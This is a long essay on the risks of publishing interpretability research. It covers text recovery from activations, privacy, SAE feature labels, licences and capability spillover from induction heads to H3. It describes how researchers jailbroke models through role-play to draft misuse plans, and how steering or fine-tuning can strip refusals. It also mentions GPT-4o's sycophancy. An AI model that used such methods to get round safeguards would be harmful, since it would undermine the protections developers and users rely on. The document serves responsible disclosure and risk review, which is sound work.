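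Rounding the activations saves space but offers little protection. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models and looked for prompts that had become indistinguishable. He found none at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits, mainly in the deeper layers. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart were closer together when the texts were long, so rounding may hide more in long documents than in short ones. But if two prompts occasionally become indistinguishable, the attacker still has only two candidates instead of one.

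Adding random noise works better in some settings. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that reduced a search engine's performance by only 2% and cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. They tested a simple version of their attack that did not adjust for the noise. Dong and colleagues found that noise protected language model activations less well. When they added noise to the model's input, they could still recover the text at levels that ruined the model's exam results. Noise strong enough to stop the attack reduced the model to guessing.

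A proof by Nikolaou and colleagues helps explain why a little noise isn't enough. SIPIT still recovers the whole text if, at every position,

‖noise‖ < Δ/2

where Δ is the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce there. Noise above this level removes the guarantee, but the attack may still work.

These experiments are not fully conclusive for research data. Dong and colleagues tested whether a model could still answer questions from noisy activations, but a researcher only needs her probe to work, and a probe for something as obvious as French might still work despite a lot of noise. An author who wants to rely on noise would have to test on her own file whether the probe still works and whether SIPIT still recovers the text.

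Releasing a script that computes the activations from public text is usually simpler than releasing the activations. Recovering Wikipedia text from activations harms nobody, but activations computed from private text are private too, so a study that publishes them exposes personal data and isn't analysis-only. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating final-layer activations and the text as equally sensitive. That seems right for files that include activations for every token, and a sensible precaution for other files.

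SAE outputs need the same care. Some researchers may prefer to share the list of active features for each token because it takes far less space than the full activation. But anyone with the SAE's decoder can convert this list back into an approximate activation and run the attack on that. Whether the approximation is good enough for SIPIT depends on the SAE, and an SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately offers less protection.

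### Conversations and memorised text

Researchers like real conversations because invented ones tend to be too tidy. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and they have agreed at most to the service's terms. A researcher who obtains such conversations should find out whether the users agreed to publication or only to analysis, and whether they can withdraw consent. Withdrawal is difficult once other files have been derived from the conversations. If a user asks for her conversation to be removed, the publisher can delete the text, but her words may remain in a file of activations that someone computed from it and put on another website.

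Removing names only partly protects the people in a dataset. Dong and colleagues used popular public datasets that others had anonymised, and checked them by hand for identifying details. Their ethics board required no further review because the study had no human participants, but they rightly acknowledged that this exemption might not settle every ethical question. To demonstrate the attack, their paper prints a 384-token message, taken from a mental-health dataset, about a quarrel between former partners over their children. The message includes no names, but someone who knows the family might well recognise it. The dataset was already public, so the paper adds little exposure, though it brings the message to readers who would never have opened the dataset.

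Two of their other choices are easy to copy. They linked to the original dataset pages and provided processing scripts instead of uploading the datasets again, so a record removed from the original page doesn't remain in their release. They also informed OpenAI, Meta and the Qwen team of their findings. The fake names in the hospital notes are another good solution, because they let researchers measure how many names leak without exposing any patients.

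A study can also reveal personal text that its authors never collected. Badger points out that, roughly speaking, a model's weights hold what it learned in training and its activations hold information about its current input. Recovering a prompt from activations is therefore a different leak from getting a model to recite its training data. Suppose a team studying memorisation finds that a public model completes a phrase with a stranger's name and telephone number. The model could already do this, and in principle anyone could have found it, but if the team prints the example, readers no longer need to search for it. The team can report the number of such cases and black out the details without any scientific loss. They should black out the phrase as well, since anyone could type it into the model.

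The law on this is unsettled. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, and doubted that records people extract from them are. Nikolaou and colleagues object that this analysis concerns training data and doesn't apply to activations, which encode a user's exact words. They want anyone who stores or transmits activations to have the same legal duties as if they were handling the text itself. They are computer scientists, and their opinion has no legal force. Even if the commissioner is right about weights, that probably wouldn't protect a team that printed someone's telephone number in an appendix.

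### Prompts that elicit harmful output

Researchers who study how a model refuses need a list of requests it should refuse. Most of these requests are harmless to publish. A reader learns nothing about explosives from the question "How do I build a bomb?", and a criminal could easily come up with the same question.

Model answers need checking before release. To compare a model that complies with one that refuses, researchers often generate a full answer to each question. Some of these answers may be accurate. Even if they are all useless as instructions, someone could use them to fine-tune away a model's protections. Since 100 examples can be enough to remove most of those protections, a few hundred harmful questions with compliant answers may be all the data they need. A researcher can publish the questions and the score for each answer, and withhold the answers or share them with other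 researchers on request.

Prompts that get past a model's safeguards can be misused immediately, because anyone can paste them into a chat window, and they sometimes work even on closed models. Authors who need such prompts can warn the developers and print only enough of them to explain the finding. Publishing a prompt does little harm once the developer has blocked it.

The risk of releasing a list of questions also depends on its subject. Questions written by virologists to test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens can reveal which steps experts consider difficult, which a layperson wouldn't know. A keyword filter may rate these questions no more dangerous than a list about insulting celebrities. In a field like this, someone who understands the subject should review even the questions.

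### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope, and Goodfire has released some for Llama models. Other researchers, and anyone who wants to steer these models, can use the released SAEs instead of training their own.

Most features respond to ordinary subjects such as days of the week, but an SAE for a capable model will probably have some that respond to poisons, malware or racial abuse. A label such as "synthesis of nerve agents" shows that the model represents the subject, and where. The label doesn't give instructions for the synthesis, but strengthening the feature may make the model output information it was trained to withhold. The authors can test this by steering with the worrying features and reading the model's output.

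Reviewers can't test every feature. The SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated have between 4,000 and 128,000 features. At one minute per label, a reviewer would need over 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to get through the largest. Searching the labels for words like "weapon" is much quicker, but depends on the labels being right.

Feature labels are often wrong in ways that matter for risk review. The usual check on a label is whether it predicts when the feature is active in other texts. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but so rarely that a random sample of texts may contain neither. In that case, the check could not catch a label that mentions only Socrates. If the feature responded to a nerve agent instead of Los Angeles, a keyword search of the labels would treat it as a philosophy feature. Zhang and Wang also found that the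 features that contribute most to the activations tend to be the hardest to interpret. In the typical SAE they tested, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and in some SAEs they made up more than 30%. A reviewer with little time could start with the most frequently active features and then sample the rare ones.

Authors who find a hazardous feature can leave out its label or remove the feature. Neither gives much protection on an open-weight model, because anyone can write a new label by reading the texts that activate the feature, and anyone with enough computing power can train a new SAE. Both take effort, though, and most people who browse the labels out of curiosity won't bother. Removal may also make the SAE less accurate for everyone else. It seems justified for a feature that steering tests have shown to bring out dangerous instructions,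 but probably not for one that merely has an alarming label.

Labels can also raise a privacy problem, because many SAE releases show the texts behind each label. This is harmless if the texts come from public web pages, but a release based on private conversations would publish excerpts from them. In that case, a feature for suicidal thoughts would come with a selection of the messages that express them most strongly.

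### Whether the model's licence applies

Some open-weight models have licences that restrict what people may do with derivatives of the model. Whether an SAE or a file of activations is a derivative depends on how the licence defines the word.

A narrow definition of a derivative might include only modified copies of the weights. An SAE would then be free of the model's terms, because it has its own weights and contains none of the model's. A copy of the model with a steering vector saved into its bias would clearly be a derivative. A broad definition might include anything made using the model or its outputs. That would probably include the SAE, because it was trained entirely on the model's activations, and its developers might have to pass on the model's restrictions to their own users. Activations themselves are hard to classify under either definition, because they are not weights, and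 a lawyer who wrote "outputs" was probably thinking of text and images.

When the licence's wording is unclear, authors can ask the developer or release their files under terms at least as strict as the model's. They should state the exact version of the model, since a developer may change the licence between versions. The texts they ran through the model may have their own licences. Converting a dataset licensed for non-commercial research into activations doesn't make it available for commercial use, particularly if others can recover the text from the activations.

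A licence mainly affects people who care about obeying it. A company may decide against using an SAE whose licence forbids commercial use, but the licence won't deter a fraudster.

### When language models look for the misuse

Someone who wants to misuse a paper can now ask a language model how, instead of reading the paper and working it out herself. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* with 51 papers on topics from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, ten of them on interpretability. They chose papers whose methods or data looked easy to misuse.

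The researchers used three models: GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-pro. They first got past the models' safeguards by having each model play a character in a novel. Each model then picked out the datasets, tools and methods in a paper that somebody could misuse, and invented a harmful research question. From this it wrote a proposal in seven stages, including a web search for suitable datasets, an experimental design and a description of possible results. One of the papers presented a tool for measuring bias in language models. GPT-4.1 proposed using it to find biases that such tools miss, and exploiting those biases to manipulate people covertly.

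All three models produced proposals that Hashemi and colleagues considered harmful and technically plausible in all five research areas. Each model wrote one proposal per paper, for a total of 153. The same three models then rated every proposal from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. The table shows the average overall scores.

| Judge | Proposals by GPT-4.1 | Proposals by Grok-3 | Proposals by Gemini-2.5-pro |
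|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

No human rated the proposals, so it is impossible to tell which judge was most accurate. GPT-4.1 scored the same proposals 0.7 to 0.85 points higher than Gemini did, a large gap when most scores lie between 3 and 5. The judges agreed most on harmfulness and less on whether a plan was feasible or sound, which is unfortunate because it is much harder to know whether a harmful plan would work than to imagine one. In one case GPT-4.1 recorded that a proposal named its dataset when it didn't, and the other two judges identified the omission. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the models favoured their own proposals, but GPT-4.1 seems to have scored every model's proposals generously. It rated its own no higher than Grok's and lower than Gemini's.

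Nobody carried out any of the proposals. The researchers had also picked promising papers and told the models to find a misuse, so it is unsurprising that the models found some. The experiment also has no baseline, so it can't show how much the released materials added. In a pilot, the researchers gave a model a harmful question about election disinformation that they had written without basing it on a paper, and the model still wrote a malicious proposal.

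Language models weaken the common reassurance that few people would understand an interpretability paper well enough to misuse it, because a model can explain the paper and suggest what to try. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones might write better plans, though they might also refuse more often. To find out what a release adds, researchers would have to collect proposals written with and without it and have experts judge blind whether each would work.

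## Whether interpretability findings make models more capable

Even if nobody misuses a model, interpretability research might also do harm by helping developers build stronger ones. This would be a capability spillover, a gain in what AI models can do that comes from research with another aim. Most conference forms have no question about it, and NeurIPS exempts generic improvements from its question on broader impacts.

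People who worry about spillover mostly believe that AI is already advancing faster than researchers can make it safe. Someone who doesn't could agree that a paper sped up AI and count that as a benefit. It therefore helps to ask separately whether spillover happens, whether it is harmful, and whether a single paper's author could foresee it.

### The debate over publishing

AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that there is no general rule for deciding whether to publish interpretability research. They said it depends mainly on how much a result advances alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

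They saw several ways an interpretability result could advance capabilities. Making a network easier to understand might directly improve it, although they knew of no case of this happening. A finding might give someone else an idea for a stronger design. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, since a developer who can check whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer trial runs.

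Hobbhahn and Chan still saw strong reasons to publish. Alignment probably needs many people, newcomers never see drafts that circulate privately, and outsiders catch mistakes. But they wanted researchers to show any result with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first. They thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest, because these can change how developers design and train models. Probes seemed less risky to them, and finding another circuit of a familiar kind seemed to carry very little risk. They also warned that a few papers will account for most of the effect. Publishing five minor results without incident is therefore little evidence about the effect of a major one.

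Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same year that the field would eventually have to stop publishing some of its results. He supports interpretability research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if it ever succeeds enough to matter for safety, he expects it to lead to serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe. He would like researchers in different organisations to share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He also thinks that secrecy about direct capabilities research is much more urgent, and that closing off interpretability too early would hinder its growth.

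Soares assumes that the same understanding helps both alignment and capabilities. Another researcher in the debate gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A tool that explained AlphaGo well enough for a programmer to rewrite it by hand without a neural network would help both enormously. A tool that can't do anything like that is safe to publish but doesn't help alignment much. If this is right, the lack of spillover so far is not very reassuring, because it may only mean that interpretability doesn't work very well yet.

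Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and both sides of the debate over publishing cite this fact. Those who favour publishing infer that a paper adds a lot to the small field and almost nothing to the large one. Those who worry about it infer that most readers will use the paper to build stronger models. Which inference is better depends on whether useful ideas are scarcer in capabilities or in alignment. If there are dozens of ways to improve a model, one more adds little, while a single workable way to align one could be very valuable. But this favours publication only if the paper helps develop such an alignment method, which is hard to show for most papers.

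Defenders of openness also point out that interpretability software improves when many people use it, report its problems and fix them. One of them would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. The six-month figure is a guess, and people who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous would refuse the trade.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is worth worrying about. They argue that people who spend their careers trying to improve training find it hard, so someone who isn't trying seems unlikely to succeed. A critic replied that many physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to build a weapon.

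### Whether defenders have the advantage

Hobbhahn had earlier argued more optimistically in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, using a comparison from biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine certainly have a dangerous virus, but they may not get the vaccine. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without anyone having to create a new virus. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is mostly like the second kind of research.

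One reason he gives is that a developer can act at once on what an interpretability tool shows, for example by switching off a dangerous model, but would still have to invent an improvement to make a model stronger. Another is that researchers can develop the tools on small, harmless models and use them during training, before deployment. He also considers interpretability close to necessary for alignment, because developers will want to check that a model has learned the right concept, but optional for capabilities, because they can try a change and see whether the score goes up.

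The last reason seems the strongest. The first depends on interpretability tools working, and so far they have seldom made a difference to safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field on most counts but admits that it hasn't come close to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without using any circuit or feature. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more encouraging case, in which Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude. It also cites a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

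Hobbhahn thinks the advantage may nearly disappear when a study explains one specific phenomenon very well. He mentions Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, where a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. If somebody used that analysis to make models generalise sooner, training would become faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the state of the art. Hobbhahn agreed that publishing it had been right on balance.

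### From induction heads to H3

The most cited case began with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in detail in 2022. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once and the model reads "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, which is its ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights.

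Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve a rival to the transformer called a state space model. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model carries a running summary x from one token to the next:

x(new) = A·x(old) + B·u

y = C·x(new) + D·u

Here u is the input for the current token, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices learned in training. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But state space models were worse than transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

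"Hungry Hungry Hippos" turned the induction head into a test. A tiny model reads a sequence of 30 symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker reappears at the end, the model must name the symbol that followed it the first time. In a second test, the model must remember pairs, so the right answer after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2.

| Two-layer model | Marker test, % correct | Pairs test, % correct |
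|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models were poor at recalling what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both by chaining two state space models with multiplications between them. In the pairs test, the first model stores the previous token. If that token was "a", a multiplication passes the current value, 2, to the second model, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the 2.

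The new layer also helped with ordinary text. The team trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than the older design and almost as good as the transformer. With two ordinary attention layers added, both designs beat the transformer, and H3's lead over the older design shrank to 0.2 points. Fu and colleagues scaled up the version with two attention layers, so induction heads contributed less to the headline result than people tend to assume.

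With 2.7 billion parameters, this hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before anyone studied induction heads. Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster training algorithm for graphics cards. They call it critical for reaching billions of parameters, and it is unrelated to interpretability.

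The team learned what to test, and why it mattered, from research on induction heads. Hobbhahn and Chan report that the team confirmed this research was a core motivation. The research didn't show the team how to build the layer, which the team describes as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an existing form of attention that needs less compute. The pairs test comes from a paper published in 2016, the year before the transformer appeared. Someone could have used the test to find the same weakness without knowing about induction heads, though perhaps later.

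It is less clear how long the gain lasted. The tests in the H3 paper stop at 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. The idea seems to have outlasted H3. Orgad and colleagues credit induction heads with directly influencing Mamba, a later state space model in which the input determines what the summary keeps. Tri Dao worked on both H3 and Mamba. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed state space models among the competitive alternatives to transformers. None of this shows how much worse Mamba would have been without the interpretability research.

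When AI safety researchers discussed H3 in 2023, one called it a real-world example of what had been a theoretical worry. Another thought it should hardly change anyone's mind, because people had credited interpretability with advances before and, as far as he knew, none had reached the best models. They mostly agreed about what the H3 team had done but disagreed about what should count. The first thought it was enough that a safety-minded paper had given capabilities researchers an idea, while the second counted only gains that persist in much larger models. Few new architectures produce such gains, whatever inspired them, so a few failed ideas are weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

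### Potts's longer list

Potts thinks interpretability has already improved AI many times. His examples include H3 and BASED, both state space models, and a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a state-of-the-art image classifier. He also writes that long, careful study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. In a related example, researchers studied how transformers represent the position of each token, found the limits of the early method, and replaced it with better ones that helped make very long prompts possible.

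These improvements are real, but Potts defines interpretability very broadly, to include informal analysis that also draws on intuition and trial and error. By that definition, almost any engineer who works out why a model fails and then fixes it is doing interpretability. This makes his claim hard to dispute, but the claim shows little about the more specialised papers whose authors say on a form that they only analysed a public model.

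A 2024 citation analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, summarised by Orgad and colleagues, found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their concepts, and that most citations don't credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Citations may understate the papers' influence, because companies leave some of their work unpublished and engineers don't cite everything they read. Still, the finding is consistent with the view that some interpretability papers help make models more capable but most don't.

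Potts was answering people who consider interpretability useless, so he had reason to emphasise its successes. A researcher filling in an ethics form has reason to play down the uses of her findings. Sometimes both incentives apply to the same paper, but an author who writes in her introduction that her findings could guide the design of better models can hardly write in her checklist that they have no path to any application.

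### Using interpretability in training

Sharkey and colleagues describe more direct ways interpretability could improve performance. It could help developers choose training data, track which abilities a model acquires during training, and skip computation that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a paper shows that a public model with forty layers works just as well without ten of them. Every company that runs the model could save about a quarter of its computing costs, even if the researchers changed nothing and released only a chart.

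Work on training data has produced a clear measured gain. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study of robots that learn from demonstrations. The study used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a particular example were missing from its training data, to identify demonstrations that made the robot worse. It achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

That study stopped being analysis-only when the researchers trained a robot on the selected demonstrations, but much of the gain came from the ranking used to select them. If they had published only the ranking, the study would have counted as analysis-only, yet anyone with the same data could have deleted the worst demonstrations and retrained. The definition is therefore a poor guide to spillover, because a study that meets it can still contain advice on how to train the next model.

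Other researchers build interpretability into a model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models trained to work with a library of concepts fixed beforehand. To reach the same quality as ordinary models, these models needed only a small percentage more computing, and that percentage stayed about the same over a thousandfold range of computing power. People often assume that such constraints harm a model more as it grows. The larger models also used the concepts more independently and in closer agreement with their meanings.

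This work is not analysis-only, because it creates new models. It isn't a capability gain, since the interpretable models still cost slightly more. If the result holds up, it is evidence that developers don't have to choose between models they understand and models that work well. It may not hold everywhere, because the concepts were mostly document topics, which are probably easier to supervise than something like deception, and the training ended with supervised fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning that many chat models go through.

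The same paper suggests that developers could later reward a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an earlier proposal to give models human feedback on how they reach an answer, so that they learn to do the right thing for the right reasons. It also mentions the danger that developers would be training the model to look the way they want. The model could then become more useful while the tool for inspecting it became less reliable, which would be bad for safety on balance.

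*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how training produces a model's behaviour, distinguishes three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting the result of training, intervening in it, and designing it. Prediction can remain analysis-only if researchers use saved checkpoints of a public model, as Wang and colleagues did. Intervention and design both produce new models. Prediction could still speed up AI development, because a developer who knows in advance that a design will fail saves the cost of training it. *Position* lists research on how circuits form as some of the most promising work in this area, but calls progress "real but uneven".

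### Whether a stronger model is a harm

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by what it lets people do, and they count better performance as a success. They note that others consider safety the only proper goal and treat performance gains as a dual-use problem. Evidence about H3 can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether faster AI progress is good.

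Those who consider faster AI progress harmful argue that safety research needs time. If a finding brings dangerous models forward by a month, researchers have one month less to learn how to control them. The formula for marginal risk counts attempts at misuse and leaves out this lost time. One could estimate the harm by multiplying the months lost by the harm per month, but nobody has a credible figure for either.

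Some spillover into capabilities may be tolerable, depending on how models get better. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that it may be safer for models to become more efficient because people understand them than to improve through size and trial and error. However, they add that other developers would probably modify the understandable designs in ways that make them hard to understand again.

Many improvements also can't be clearly classed as either safety or capability gains. Orgad and colleagues list failures that persist or get worse as models grow, such as making things up and breaking under adversarial inputs. A model that no longer invents legal precedents is safer for a law firm's clients, and the firm will also buy more of it. Anyone who objects to this as capability spillover has to object to much of safety research. It seems more reasonable to worry only about findings that mainly make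 models cheaper to train or more generally capable, and do little to make them easier to check or control.

### Whether an author can foresee it

Most authors can't predict precisely how much their findings will improve models' capabilities. Suppose one interpretability paper in a thousand leads to an important advance. An author who always predicts "none" will be right 99.9% of the time but will miss that paper, so her accuracy is no evidence that she could recognise it. In a 2023 debate, one researcher expected that people would often learn only years after publication which insights had helped capabilities more than alignment.

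Sometimes, though, it is possible to foresee that a finding could help make models more capable. The work on induction heads offered an explanation for most of a valuable ability of transformers. Anyone trying to build a rival to the transformer had an obvious reason to check whether their own design had that ability, and Fu and colleagues did so within the year. This is easier to see afterwards, but an author could have asked who else would want to know. By contrast, it is hard to think of a developer who would change anything after learning that a probe can distinguish French from English in the middle layers of GPT-2 small.

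One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted proposed asking whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without also improving understanding. He thought that trying to trace indirect effects was mostly futile and could paralyse people. In his opinion, newcomers in particular worry far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce an advance by accident. That seems right for individual authors, but it leaves unexamined the gradual effect of the whole field, which Shevlane and Dafoe would want researchers to consider.

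Authors can judge whether a finding might make models more capable by considering what a developer could change because of it. A finding deserves closer review if it explains why one architecture beats another, shows which computation a developer could leave out, or ranks training examples by their value. Before publishing such a result, an author could ask a few colleagues what they would build with it. Other authors can write that they tested no change to architecture, training or data and know of none that their results suggest. A reader can check the first claim against the paper, and the second is limited to what the authors know because nobody can promise much more.

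## Four studies assessed from start to finish

Six questions cover most of what matters in a risk assessment: what the researchers do to the model, what they release, who could misuse the release, what those people can already do, how bad successful misuse would be, and who benefits from the study. The four studies assessed here are invented, but each closely resembles published work. The table covers the first two questions, which are the easiest to answer.

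| Study | What the authors do to the model | What they release |
|---|---|---|
| A. A circuit in GPT-2 small | Patch activations while the model reads sentences built from templates | The paper, the templates and the code |
| B. Refusal in a current open-weight chat model | Strengthen or weaken features while the model answers | The paper, and code that finds and adjusts the features |
| C. Features of a protein model | Read activations and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them | The paper, the SAE and a label for every feature |
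| D. Personal traits of chatbot users | Read activations from real conversations and train probes on them | The paper, the code and the trained probes |

All four teams leave the model's weights unchanged. Only study A is analysis-only by the strict definition, because the other three teams release something that people could use to steer a model.

### Study A: a circuit in GPT-2 small

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri did almost exactly this study when they mapped how GPT-2 small tracks names. They generated every prompt from fixed templates, and they plan to publish their code under a permissive licence. They don't publish a fixed dataset because anyone with the scripts can recompute the activations.

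Anyone who can program could use this release, but a harmful use is hard to identify. GPT-2 small was not trained to refuse requests, so it has no safeguard to remove, and a fraudster would get better text from any free chatbot. Even successful misuse would therefore do practically no harm, so there is no need to show that attackers have easier methods.

Other researchers benefit most from this study, because controls like the one it used make people less likely to trust a circuit that isn't there. A classifier could tell two kinds of altered prompt apart by their wording alone, so Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri built a second comparison in which both kinds contained each name equally often. Accuracy from the wording alone was then 55%, close to guessing, while accuracy from the patching data was still 100%.

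Study A is low risk. Its authors could still describe it badly:

> "We only analyse a public model, so this work poses no risk."

The authors of study B could write the same sentence, so it tells a reader nothing about what makes A harmless. A better version is hardly longer:

> "We ran GPT-2 small, with its weights unchanged, on sentences we generated from templates. We release the templates and code, but no activations, probes or other trained files. Our method could help people trace behaviour in stronger models, but we have not tested this. We will reassess the risk before we release anything computed from real text."

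Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's statement contains most of this. They list what they leave out and say that better tools could indirectly cause harm by helping capable people adapt a model's behaviour in undesirable ways.

The assessment would change if the authors released private text, or files from which others could recover it. Suppose that, after publication, they test whether the circuit also works on natural sentences by running the model on 1,000 private messages from a patients' support group. They find that it does, and so that others can check, they upload the activations for every token, which could let someone recover the messages.

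The paper is as harmless as before, but the new file could do harm. At the speed of Nikolaou and colleagues' attack, recovering 1,000 messages of 20 tokens each would take about eight hours. The weakness of GPT-2 small was the best argument for calling the study low risk, but it doesn't reduce this risk, because the harm comes from what the patients wrote.

Under NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, researchers should minimise the exposure of identifying information unless the people concerned have given informed consent. Uploading the activations amounts to publishing the patients' messages, so the patients would have to agree to it. The authors could instead answer the reader's question by publishing the average patching effect for each layer over all 1,000 messages. If they do upload activations, they should also correct the old risk statement, because people who find it in the repository will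 otherwise assume that it covers the new file.

### Study B: refusal in an open-weight chat model

Study B identifies the SAE features that make a current open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. In a similar paper, *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) investigated why some features need much stronger steering than others. For each feature, they measured the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 test prompts by ten percentage points.

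They found that features with many close neighbours among the SAE's directions tend to be easier to steer. A push along one direction also moves the model along similar ones, and if the neighbours promote refusal as well, the effects add up. The rank correlation between this crowding and steering difficulty reached −0.55 in Gemma-2 9B, but at best −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation disappeared among the features that responded to steering at all. Crowding can therefore help researchers choose promising features in some models, but they still need to test them.

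Khan and colleagues tested only ways to make models refuse more. They leave the opposite, which an attacker would want, to later work, but acknowledge that their method could make refusals easier to suppress. Programmers who already run open-weight models at home are best placed to use such a finding. If study B's code runs the whole method with one command, people who don't understand it could use it too.

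Most of these people can already fine-tune the refusals away or download one of thousands of modified models. But each modified model is a copy of a particular original, so study B should report whether modified copies of its own model exist. It should also report how a fine-tuned version of the model performs on the same prompts used to test the study's method. Without that comparison, the study hasn't shown that attackers have easier ways to remove refusals from this particular model.

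The comparison depends on recognising refusals reliably. Khan and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "I cannot". An independent judge identified 80 refusals among 160 answers, but the search found only 46 of them. It missed polite refusals worded differently. This error was conservative for their purpose, but a team using the same search to measure attacks would count some polite refusals as compliance and overrate both its own method and the alternative.

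If someone succeeded, the harm would depend on the model. A compliant copy of one of today's strongest open-weight models could give a criminal much more help with hacking than the models of 2024 did. The work also helps defenders. Khan and colleagues suggest that safety teams could identify the features that respond to a weak push before deploying a steered model.

The paper in study B probably adds little risk, provided that fine-tuning gets around the same model's safeguards about as well. If fine-tuning failed on this model, the verdict would reverse, because the finding might then be the first practical way around those safeguards. The code may add risk even if the paper doesn't. In the marginal-risk formula, a one-command tool may raise the number of attempts even if it hardly changes their success rate. The researchers should publish the code that measures refusals and withhold the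 part that changes them.

A poor statement for study B is about the authors' intentions:

> "This work is for research purposes only, and we do not condone misuse."

A good one gives the comparison (the numbers here are invented):

> "Our finding could help people weaken refusals in this model, but they can already do so by fine-tuning. In September 2026, a fine-tuned copy complied with 93 of our 100 harmful test requests, compared with 90 when we adjusted the features. We release the code that measures refusals, but not the model's answers or the code that adjusts features. We tried the finding on three closed models and it had no effect. Our judgement will no longer hold if the developer makes the model resistant to fine-tuning."

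#### If the finding also works on a closed model

Suppose instead that the test on closed models succeeds. The researchers notice that the refusal features respond weakly to requests written in a certain style, and a company's closed chatbot answers the same requests. Most of the reasoning about study B then fails, because nobody outside the company can fine-tune the chatbot's weights, and an attacker needs no technical skill to type a request in that style.

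NeurIPS expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. Barez and colleagues similarly advise interpretability researchers to work with the developer of a deployed model to fix its failures before publishing a detailed analysis of them.

The researchers would stop testing once they were sure of the effect, and send the company the prompts, the dates, the chatbot version and the success rate. They would then agree with the company on a publication date and retest the chatbot before publishing. If three companies' chatbots have the weakness, all three companies need the warning, preferably on the same day.

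The NeurIPS code has no deadline, and doesn't cover what to do if a company has no procedure or never replies. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days and then publish. The months between submission and the conference give the company longer than that, but only if the authors don't post the paper online in the meantime. They should write to the company before they submit, because reviewers will read the finding.

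In study B, prior notice lets the company fix the closed model, but the fix doesn't reach downloaded copies of the open-weight model. After the fix, the authors can describe the closed model's weakness quite fully, but the case for withholding the feature-adjusting code is unchanged.

### Study C: labelled features of a protein model

Protein and genome models resemble language models but learn from sequences of amino acids or DNA letters instead of words. SAEs work on them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found features that correspond to known patterns in DNA, such as the short stretches where gene-regulating proteins attach.

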